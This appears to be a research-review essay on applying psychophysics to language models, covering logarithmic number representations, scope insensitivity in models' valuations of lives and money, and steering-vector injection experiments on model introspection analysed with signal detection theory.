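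This method assumed the log-odds scale. A linear scale would have satisfied the same requirement, because the difference between a probability and 50% also changes sign for the complement. A linear probe trained directly on the log-odds fitted the training questions almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Gemma's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions and the training set had at most 3,456 questions, so the probe could have memorised them, and its failure isn't evidence against log-odds. The hidden state also came from just before the model answered, and the recovered probabilities correlated at 0.90 with the written ones, so they may partly reflect the number Gemma was about to write.

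No study appears to have measured the spacing of event probabilities inside a language model, as Cacioli did for numbers. The same distance-matrix method would work if the events included very rare and almost certain ones and the questions did not state their probabilities. On a log-odds scale, the distances from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99% are about equal. On a linear scale, the distance from 0.1% to 1% is a tenth of the other two, and on a logarithmic scale, the distance from 90% to 99% is almost zero compared with the other two.

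## Could a compressed scale distort judgments of risk and size?

A language model that represents numbers on a logarithmic scale could still judge their sizes correctly, because a logarithm loses no information and a later layer of the network could recover the original number. Engineers multiplied correctly on slide rules, which are also logarithmic. If a model places 1,000 and 1,000,000 only three tenfold steps apart, that does not by itself mean it will treat a disaster that kills a million people as only somewhat worse than one that kills a thousand.

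Compression distorts a judgment only if there is also another problem. The internal value may be noisy, which shifts the best estimate towards typical values, or the readout may use the logarithm as if it were the quantity itself.

### Noise and shrinkage

Economists have worked out what noise would do to human choices. Khaw, Li and Woodford consider a choice between a sure sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), they assume that the brain holds each amount as its natural logarithm plus noise with a standard deviation of ν. The logarithms of the amounts on offer vary around a typical value with a standard deviation of σ. As in other cases of central tendency, the best estimate lies between the typical value and the measurement, and the measurement's weight is

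β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

A person who always picks the option with the higher estimated payoff will take the gamble half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Without noise, β is 1, and a gamble with a 58% chance of winning has to pay 1.72 times a sure sum to match it, which is exactly fair. If β is 0.8, the gamble has to pay 1.98 times as much, so a person offered a sure $10 wants a prize of about $19.80 instead of $17.20. The person looks risk-averse but is only making the best use of imprecise numbers.

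The formula depends on the ratio of X to C, not on how much money is at stake. Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 students, who each made several hundred choices between gambles and sure sums from $5.55 to $31.40. The choice curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided when plotted against the ratio, although the $31.40 curve was slightly off. The researchers chose awkward amounts and a 58% chance so that the students wouldn't calculate the answer, since exact arithmetic would avoid the bias.

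Noise of a plausible size would have little effect in a language model. If a model's readout is as imprecise as Llama's answers to Cacioli's mixed-format questions, its Weber fraction is 0.20 and ν is about 0.19. β would then fall to 0.8 only if σ were as low as 0.38, meaning that about two-thirds of the expected amounts lie within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one. Numbers in text vary far more than that. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, β is 0.993 and the required ratio rises only from 1.72 to 1.73. Noise this small matters only when a prompt implies a narrow range of amounts.

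### Multiplying by a logarithm

A readout that uses the logarithm of a quantity as if it were the quantity itself could distort judgments much more. The table compares a 1% chance of a million deaths with a 90% chance of a thousand deaths.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Probability × log₁₀ deaths | log₁₀ probability + log₁₀ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 1,000,000 deaths | 10,000 | 0.06 | 4.00 |
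| 90% chance of 1,000 deaths | 900 | 2.70 | 2.95 |

The risk of a million deaths is 11 times worse in expected deaths, but it scores 45 times lower if one rates harm by its order of magnitude and multiplies the rating by the probability. Adding the logarithms of harm and probability, as in the last column, gives the right order because it ranks risks the same way as multiplying the original numbers. The error therefore doesn't come from the logarithm itself. Overweighting the small probability, with 6% in place of 1%, raises the product only to 0.36, which is too little to correct the order.

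People also make this mistake when they multiply a probability by a severity score from 1 to 10 that tracks orders of magnitude.

### Insensitivity to scope in people

As a quantity grows, the value people place on it often grows much less than proportionally, which economists and psychologists call scope insensitivity. Slovic (2006) observes in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many.

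Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) had earlier linked this indifference to Weber and Fechner in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They found that people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk, and called the effect psychophysical numbing. In one experiment, 54 students compared aid programmes as if they were officials of a small country. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by supplying clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against programmes for roads and jobs, on a scale from −6 to 6, and rated the small-camp programme 0.65 points higher. Most knew that both programmes would save the same number of people, but 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp.

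On a logarithmic scale of people at risk, saving 4,500 out of 11,000 is a change 29 times as large as saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The students' preference for helping the smaller camp was much milder than that ratio. They may also have responded to the share of the camp saved, 41% against 2%, which requires no internal scale for lives. The researchers considered other reasons for preferring the smaller camp, such as a lower risk of riots or infection, but few students mentioned either.

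Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. The Stevens exponent was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. Changing the unit removed nearly all the compression, so a fixed internal scale can't be its only cause.

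### How models value lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did fit logarithmic curves to language models' preferences. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, with outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. From the choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, and for each kind of good they fitted

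U(N) = a · ln N + b,

where N is the quantity. The curve often fitted very well, and GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing followed it closely. The researchers discarded cases in which it fitted badly, however, and don't report how well a power law would have done.

Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only their order, so the spacing of the utilities must come from how consistently the model chooses. If GPT-4o picks 100 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 10 over 1, the fitted utilities make the two steps equal. But a linear value with noise proportional to it can produce much the same choices, so the good fit doesn't show that GPT-4o gives the two steps equal importance. The same ambiguity affects Weber's law.

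Gambles could settle whether a model values lives logarithmically. Under U = ln N, saving 32 people for certain is about as good as an even chance of saving 1,000 people or only one, although the gamble saves about 500 on average. A model with this utility function would therefore choose saving 40 people for certain over the gamble. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on lotteries and found that the larger models came closer to the expected-utility rule, but they report an average error over many kinds of outcome, not results for numbers of lives.

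The logarithm also affects how one should read their finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a).

A rate of ten to one therefore means that changing the nationality shifts the utility as much as multiplying the number by ten. In a model that barely responds to numbers, *a* is small, so a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate.

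Newer results suggest that utility can rise quite slowly with the number saved. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B's utility was 2.27 for saving two people, 2.91 for saving 60 people and 1.95 for saving 60 orcas. Saving 30 times as many people raised utility by 0.64, which is less than the 0.96 difference between saving 60 people and saving 60 orcas.

Utilities like these may have little influence on what a model does. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not make models' work better than when nothing was at stake. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), all five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, but none showed a significant effect of those preferences on agentic tasks. A distorted valuation therefore seems more likely to affect a model's advice than how hard it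 works as an agent.

### Gifts that shrink as the need grows

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments on 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In one, the models decided how much of $5 to give when a crisis affected 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 people. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. Llama 3 70B's gifts fell steeply, while those of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B did not change with the number of victims.

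Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing and notes that the logarithm of the number of victims predicted the gifts better than the number itself, with an R² of 0.060 against 0.020. But if the models valued victims on a compressed scale and gave accordingly, gifts would grow slowly with the number of victims, whereas they shrank. The comparison of fits is weak evidence, because on a linear scale from one to three million the first four counts are practically the same point. Giving less isn't clearly irrational either, since $5 might do one person some good but would make almost no difference if split among three million.

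Another of Raiyan's experiments has a similar problem. When the prompt described the victims fully, one victim received $3.60 on average and a group of eight received $3.59. The number of victims had almost no effect on the average gift, but the models could not have given the group eight times as much because the limit was $5.

### Paying for cleaner rivers

Economists test for scope by checking whether people will pay at least as much for a larger good as for a smaller one it contains. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey on water quality. Each model advised a household whether to vote for a cleaner local watershed, a cleaner watershed elsewhere, or a cleaner region that included the local watershed and was about 25 times larger. The proposed tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year. The researchers used 16,200 votes to estimate the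 highest tax at which each model would still recommend the policy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons, but only one of these reversals was statistically significant. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that the researchers could score. The table gives fitted estimates for a household income of $75,000 from the models and from the original survey of people.

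| | Everywhere improves one level: local | Everywhere improves one level: region | Worst areas reach Level 3: local | Worst areas reach Level 3: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | $1,220 | $1,058 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | $1,184 | $1,747 |
| People | $316 | $300 | $217 | $207 |

To pass the test, a model only had to value the larger region at least as much as the smaller one. The values hardly grew with the region's size. The largest increase in the table, Terra's 48%, implies a Stevens exponent of 0.12, and people paid no more for the larger region. Yet a small exponent is reasonable here because a household mostly benefits from the rivers near its home. Sonnet 5 valued the same one-level improvement at only $462 in a watershed elsewhere. Researchers can use a survey like this to find a contradiction, but not to distinguish a compressed scale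 from a sensible belief that distant rivers matter less.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than a 25-fold difference in area. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a longer description of a hotel room's harbour view almost doubled what Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay for it, and more than quadrupled the amounts for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), most of the six models tested rejected or undervalued an option that was strictly better and cost nothing. A compressed scale can't explain this failure, because any scale that rises with quantity would favour that option.

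### One model, several exponents

The best evidence that the readout controls the compression comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the source of the gambling choices discussed earlier. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, the Stevens exponents for nine chat models were between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their earlier ratings in view, and then all together in one prompt. A second task used percentage changes in a stock's price instead of sums of money.

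| What the prompt contained | Exponents for money | Exponents for stocks |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One amount and the model's earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All the amounts | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

With an exponent of 0.18, winning 50 times as much gets a rating only twice as high, while with 0.98 the rating is 46 times as high. The same model produces both curves, so the curve for a single amount can't directly show how the model represents money. Asking for a numbered list might encourage a model to spread out its answers, but the curve also straightened when the model answered one question at a time with its earlier ratings in view.

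The bounded scale probably contributes to the compression. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at about 38 out of 50 on average, so it couldn't rate £12 several times higher. With no other amounts to compare, a model also has no reference point for whether £2 is large or small. Post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) is unlikely to be the main cause, because a base version of Llama-3.1-405B, which had no post-training, still had an exponent of about 0.07.

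Direct imitation of people doesn't explain the ratings well either. Eight of the nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. People rate the two about equally in the same kind of task, and they usually give losses more weight when choosing between gambles. The study suggests that models may have learned this tendency from text, where positive words are more common than negative ones.

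No study appears to have asked models to rate the severity of harms that differ only in the number of victims. The money ratings suggest that a model used as a judge would compress severity most when it rates one case at a time, as such judges often do. Some compression is unavoidable on a scale from 0 to 10, because a linear scale that gives a million deaths a 10 gives a thousand deaths only 0.01.

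Order-of-magnitude ratings are harmless as labels, but averaging them can mislead. Suppose one system causes nine accidents with one death each and one accident with a million deaths, while another causes ten accidents with ten deaths each. If severity is the base-10 logarithm of the deaths, the first system has an average severity of 0.6 and the second an average of 1.0. The first system therefore looks safer, even though it caused over a million deaths and the second caused 100.

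### Bids in the St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game is a sharper test of whether models value money on a compressed scale. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. The classic explanation is that people value money roughly logarithmically. If a player valued each prize by its logarithm, the game would be worth exactly $4 to them.

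*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. With some randomness in the sampling, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median bid was $10, resembling human caution. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected prize $21, 26 of the 28 models bid exactly $21.

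A logarithmic value scale predicts a bid of $4 in both versions, because the prizes removed by the limit are so unlikely that they hardly affect the average logarithm. Most of the models instead bid more for the limited version, even though the limit can only make the game worse. The most likely explanation is that they repeat a familiar human answer when the expected value is infinite and calculate an answer when it is finite. Telling them to answer as a human decision-maker often lowered their bids but left most of these patterns unchanged.

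*Mind the (DH) Gap!* treats its fitted prospect-theory parameters only as a compact summary of behaviour, not as a mechanism.

No study has yet shown that an internal number scale causes a judgment of value, risk or severity. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to predict a model's utilities from its hidden states, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. But they didn't alter the representation of a number to see whether the utility changed. Cacioli did alter such representations, but only in questions about which number was larger. An experiment could test for a causal effect by shifting the hidden state for "1,000" along the magnitude direction in a question about deaths and measuring the change in the severity rating.

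### Remedies

Explicit arithmetic is the most dependable remedy where the probabilities and quantities are known. Models calculate well when a question has a finite expected value, as the shortened St Petersburg game shows. A user can ask the model for the number of deaths and the probability separately, then multiply them in ordinary code, so the model never has to compress the product into a rating. This doesn't correct errors in the estimates, and it assumes that the user cares about expected deaths.

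Converting every option to a common unit should help for a similar reason. Comparing 10,000 expected deaths with 900 takes less judgment than comparing a 1% chance of a million deaths with a 90% chance of a thousand. The choice of unit can also matter a lot to people, as the change from deaths per war to deaths per day shows, but none of these studies tests that change on models.

When a rating is the only option, showing all the cases together seems better than showing them one at a time. Doing so made the money ratings almost linear, but it won't remove every bias. In one of Raiyan's experiments, models had $5 to share between a named child and a fund for many victims. They gave the child $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest.

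Asking a model to reason first can help or hurt, depending on what it reasons about. Without reasoning, Raiyan's models gave a named victim 17 cents more than a group described by statistics. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap to 42 cents, while reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed it. Warning the models about the bias also widened the gap, because gifts to the group fell by 18 cents while gifts to the named victim stayed the same. In the water study, reasoning before naming a maximum tax multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. This change in the overall level doesn't show whether the models became more sensitive to quantity.

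People's choices may be less prone to distortion than the prices they name. The noise model in Khaw, Li and Woodford's *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) predicts that attitudes to risk should depend more on the stakes when people name a price for a gamble than when they choose between options. This may not hold for language models. Haiku's prices were more sensible than its choices when it was asked about a tax. It voted for a $3,000 tax every time for a household earning $75,000, but gave median answers of $575 to $1,650 when asked to name the maximum for a household earning $100,000.

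Asking a model how many times worse a million deaths are than a thousand would at least reveal which readout it uses. A model that divided one logarithm by the other would answer "twice", and one that first converted the logarithms back to the original numbers would answer "a thousand times". None of these studies reports the result of asking such a question.

One could also undo the compression afterwards by raising each rating to the power 1/b, where b is the Stevens exponent, but this magnifies errors. If b is 0.2, the correction is a fifth power, so a rating 10% too high becomes an estimate 61% too high. One also has to know b, which for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 changed with the number of other amounts in the prompt. A correction fitted to cases rated separately would badly exaggerate the differences between cases rated together.

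## Does psychophysics add anything to interpretability?

Interpretability researchers had probes, sparse autoencoders and patching before anyone fitted a Weber fraction to a language model. Psychophysics adds to these tools only if it predicts or reveals something they had not. The laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens have done little of this so far. Psychophysical methods, especially measuring thresholds and separating sensitivity from bias, have done more, but mostly in experiments unrelated to number.

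### What the laws predicted

The best argument for using the laws is that their predictions can fail. Before collecting data, Cacioli listed a result that would count against each part of the theory. Linear spacing would refute the claim about representation, and accuracy that depended on differences instead of ratios would refute the claim about behaviour. Constant precision would refute efficient coding, and if patching had no effect, that would mean the network doesn't use the scale. Three of these claims became main hypotheses that had to hold in both Llama and Mistral, and only the one about representation did.

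Testing representation, behaviour and cause separately also prevents the common mistake of inferring an ability from a representation. Llama and Mistral both represented durations on a log-compressed scale but compared them no better than chance. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated magnitudes about as accurately as people or better, so accuracy alone would not have revealed GPT-5 Mini's trouble with combining text and images.

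The laws have been less useful for making new discoveries. Principal component analysis had already revealed the compressed spacing, and the exponent predicted from word counts did not match the fitted one. Researchers found the digit circles and the waves, arguably the most surprising facts about number in these models, using probes and Fourier transforms. Fixing the analysis in advance also kept Cacioli from looking for the waves.

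The laws may also not suit networks at all, because they describe noisy sense organs and a network has no such noise. A Weber fraction has no units, so it should allow comparisons between models, but the estimates so far are too imprecise. Much of the explicit work on Weber's law in language models is by one researcher, Cacioli, working alone, so a single design flaw could affect several papers. That work also covers only models of at most 9 billion parameters.

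A smooth curve can also fit well because of how the data were measured. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) pushed models' hidden states towards a longer time horizon in ten steps and fitted a logistic curve to the resulting probabilities. The median R² over 468 fits was 0.99999, and the paper concludes that this S-shape is the correct form. But the probabilities came from a probe in the last layer, not from the models' answers. Probes often pass a weighted sum through a logistic function. If this one did, its output would follow a logistic curve whenever the push changed the sum at a steady rate, and the close fit would come from the probe's own formula.

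### Injecting a thought at graded strength

A psychophysicist can set the brightness of a lamp but not the brain activity that the lamp causes. In a network, researchers can set the internal activity itself. They record the hidden state for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtract the average state for other words, and add the resulting concept vector v to the hidden states during an unrelated prompt:

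new state = old state + α · v,

where α is the strength. Plotting the model's responses against α gives a psychometric function for an internal stimulus.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that an experimenter might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, Opus usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, it talked about the concept without reporting anything odd, and eventually wrote garbled text. The vector's direction also affected detection. Opus detected random vectors only when they were at least as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that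 length it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Success therefore rises with strength and then falls, whereas an ordinary psychometric function keeps rising. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same pattern when injected vectors gave a model a personality trait, while its answers became less coherent throughout. Detection rates at high strengths therefore depend on how researchers treat incoherent answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen3-235B and 31.7% in Llama 3.1 405B. To include a strength, they required only 5% of answers to be coherent in the worst layer, so some rates may rest on few answers.

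The two models named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, much less often than they detected an injection. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Detection and identification evidently have different thresholds, just as a person can hear a faint sound without recognising it.

One study predicted the shape of the curve in advance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treated the natural variation of hidden states as bell-shaped noise with covariance Σ. The best possible detector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

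α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

which grows in proportion to strength. They expected a sharp threshold, and found one in a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to report injections. It detected almost nothing below a strength of 1 and over 90% of injections at a strength of 2.

The formula also fits the researchers' finding of no false alarms. If the detection rate was 1% at a strength of 0.5 and 90% at 2, the model's cut-off for reporting an injection would be 3.5 standard deviations above its average on clean trials, and it should raise a false alarm in only about 2 of every 10,000 clean trials. But the ideal detector in this theory is a linear probe, so what the prediction adds to a probe's results is a threshold for the model's reports. The trained models were easier to steer into wrong answers than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points, so detecting an injection did not help them resist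 it.

### Sensitivity and the tendency to say yes

A model that answers "yes" to everything detects every injection. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, d′, from the criterion, c, which measures reluctance to say yes. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F)).

A d′ of 0 means that injections make no difference to the answers, and a positive c means caution. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same measures to a model's decisions about when to act, and counts acting at the wrong time as a false alarm.

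The measures clarify a result from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training, as well as a version without the direction in the hidden states that makes the model refuse requests. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the reported rates. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero would make d′ infinite, so the middle row assumes a true rate between 0.1% and 1%.

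| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40–42% | 42.3% | about 0 | 0.2 |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.1 to 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Post-training lowered the model's hit rate but created its sensitivity. The paper also concludes that refusal training hides much of the model's ability. This is exactly right if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, because removing the refusal direction then left sensitivity unchanged and only made the model more likely to say yes. If the rate was 1%, removing the refusal direction also raised sensitivity. Distinguishing between these two rates takes at least several hundred trials without an injection.

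Trials without an injection are not always a sufficient control, because the injection may push the model towards "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections in the first layer 97.3% of the time. They also made the same injections while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in other small models.

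The evidence from larger models is less clear. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 trials of Qwen without an injection, but under a strong injection Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. If the trials without an injection are the baseline, a hit rate of 53.9% gives a d′ of 2.2, counting zero false alarms as half of one because d′ is otherwise undefined. If the 29% is the baseline, d′ falls to about 0.65. The comparison is rough because the hit rate averages over several injection strengths, but most of the apparent sensitivity depends on the choice of control.

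Researchers can also use d′ to compare a model's reports with what its hidden states contain. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from two of the models, the d′ for their reports was 0.0039. Linear probes on the same kind of activations were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. If the probes' errors were balanced, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 3.5 and 1.3, compared with 0.02 for each model's reports. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident after a change, and this difference in confidence corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

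A version of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report changes scored 5.15, the highest score possible with 100 trials of each kind under the usual correction for perfect results. With 1,000 of each, a perfect score would be 6.6. The near-zero score of the untrained models also has limited meaning, because the main test rescaled activations instead of injecting a concept, and Lindsey's results suggest that models detect meaningless changes less easily. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used a meaningful state, one associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and a probe could still read it, but the model hardly reported it more often than in matched controls.

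Signal detection theory has contributed most by showing that some published detection rates measured a bias toward answering yes, which a probe or a patching experiment would not have revealed. The gap between what a probe can decode and the model's answers would be obvious without d′.

### Which injection is stronger?

Forced-choice questions avoid the yes-bias, since a general preference for "yes" doesn't help a model choose between two sentences. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked Llama which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. With injections at layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. With injections beyond layer 10, its accuracy was at chance.

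They conclude that larger differences in strength are easier to detect, but the two pairs, 2 against 6 and 3 against 7, both differ by 4. Weber's law predicts that the first pair should be easier, because its ratio is 3 and the second pair's is 2.3. Allowing for constant background noise, as psychophysicists do for weak stimuli, doesn't change the predicted order. Llama did better on 3 against 7, so its response to an injection seems to accelerate with strength rather than level off. The evidence is weak, because layer 3 was the best layer for strengths 3 and 7 and may not have been for 2 and 6.

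In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten positions contained an injected concept, with "none" as another possible answer. Averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, three models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, and wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without one. They did this well partly because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate. By patching attention heads, the researchers found that one group of heads affects whether a model reports any position, and another affects which position it reports. Restoring the first group to its normal output suppressed reports even when the second group still carried the location. This resembles the split between criterion and sensitivity, though the first group also responds to the injection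 and so doesn't act purely as a criterion.

Stevens would ask the model for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, pushed the activations of eight models along directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, and asked the models to rate the matching state from 0 to 9. Moving from a negative to a positive push raised the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But a rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than it followed the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases.

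The rating question also changed what it was supposed to measure. It moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the next ordinary turn of the conversation, and a question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as much. The usual methods for ratings rely on the stimulus staying the same when someone is asked about it, so they can't simply carry over.

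### How far can a hidden state move before the output changes?

Researchers can also measure thresholds without asking the model questions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved hidden states gradually from one prompt's state towards another's. The output barely changed within certain regions but changed abruptly at their borders. Untrained networks had no such regions, and the borders were sharper after more training and in larger models.

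These regions may explain why Llama compared strong injections better than weak ones. A logarithmic response is steepest for the weakest stimuli, but a response that starts flat becomes steep only for stronger ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used thresholds to test a theory. Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another. To compute reliably, a network should respond to real features and suppress mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated early hidden states towards one feature, towards another and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the smallest rotation that changed a late layer by a set amount. If x and y are the parts of a push along the two directions, and x₀ and y₀ are the pushes that suffice alone, the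 threshold for mixtures follows

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. The theory requires p to be above 2, meaning that a mixture needs a larger push than either feature alone. For directions that stood for concepts such as gender or wealth, the median p was 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B and stayed above 2 in five other models. For random directions, the median was 2.02. In a small artificial network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4.

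Vision scientists use much the same design, called summation at threshold, to find out whether the eye has separate detectors for two patterns. Here it confirmed a prediction that probes and sparse features had not been used to test, though the prediction came from a theory of networks, not a psychophysical law. The effect is small, since with p at 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for features by looking for a high p, but the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.

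### Pictures that match only for a network

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, and colour scientists call such a pair metamers. *MAME* defines metamers more generally as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the idea to networks that recognise images and sounds. They adjusted an artificial image until it produced the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image did. If people and the network treat the same images as equivalent, people should recognise the artificial image too.

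*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the results, which cover more than a dozen image networks and 16 categories of object. People could still recognise some of the images made from early layers, but those made from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. The same happened with spoken words. Training networks on images altered to fool them improved human recognition the most, but did not close the gap between people and networks.

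Accuracy scores had not revealed this, because the networks classified natural images well. A probe would not easily have found it either, because probes test for information that a hidden state keeps, whereas metamers show which differences it discards. But networks never receive such noise-like images in normal use, so matching activity on them does not necessarily mean that a network makes errors on ordinary pictures.

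Much of the mismatch is specific to each network. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people tend not to recognise a network's metamers when other networks can't recognise them either. Images adjusted to match the late layers of several networks at once can look natural, apparently because the networks all ignore differences that don't matter for the task but don't share one another's quirks.
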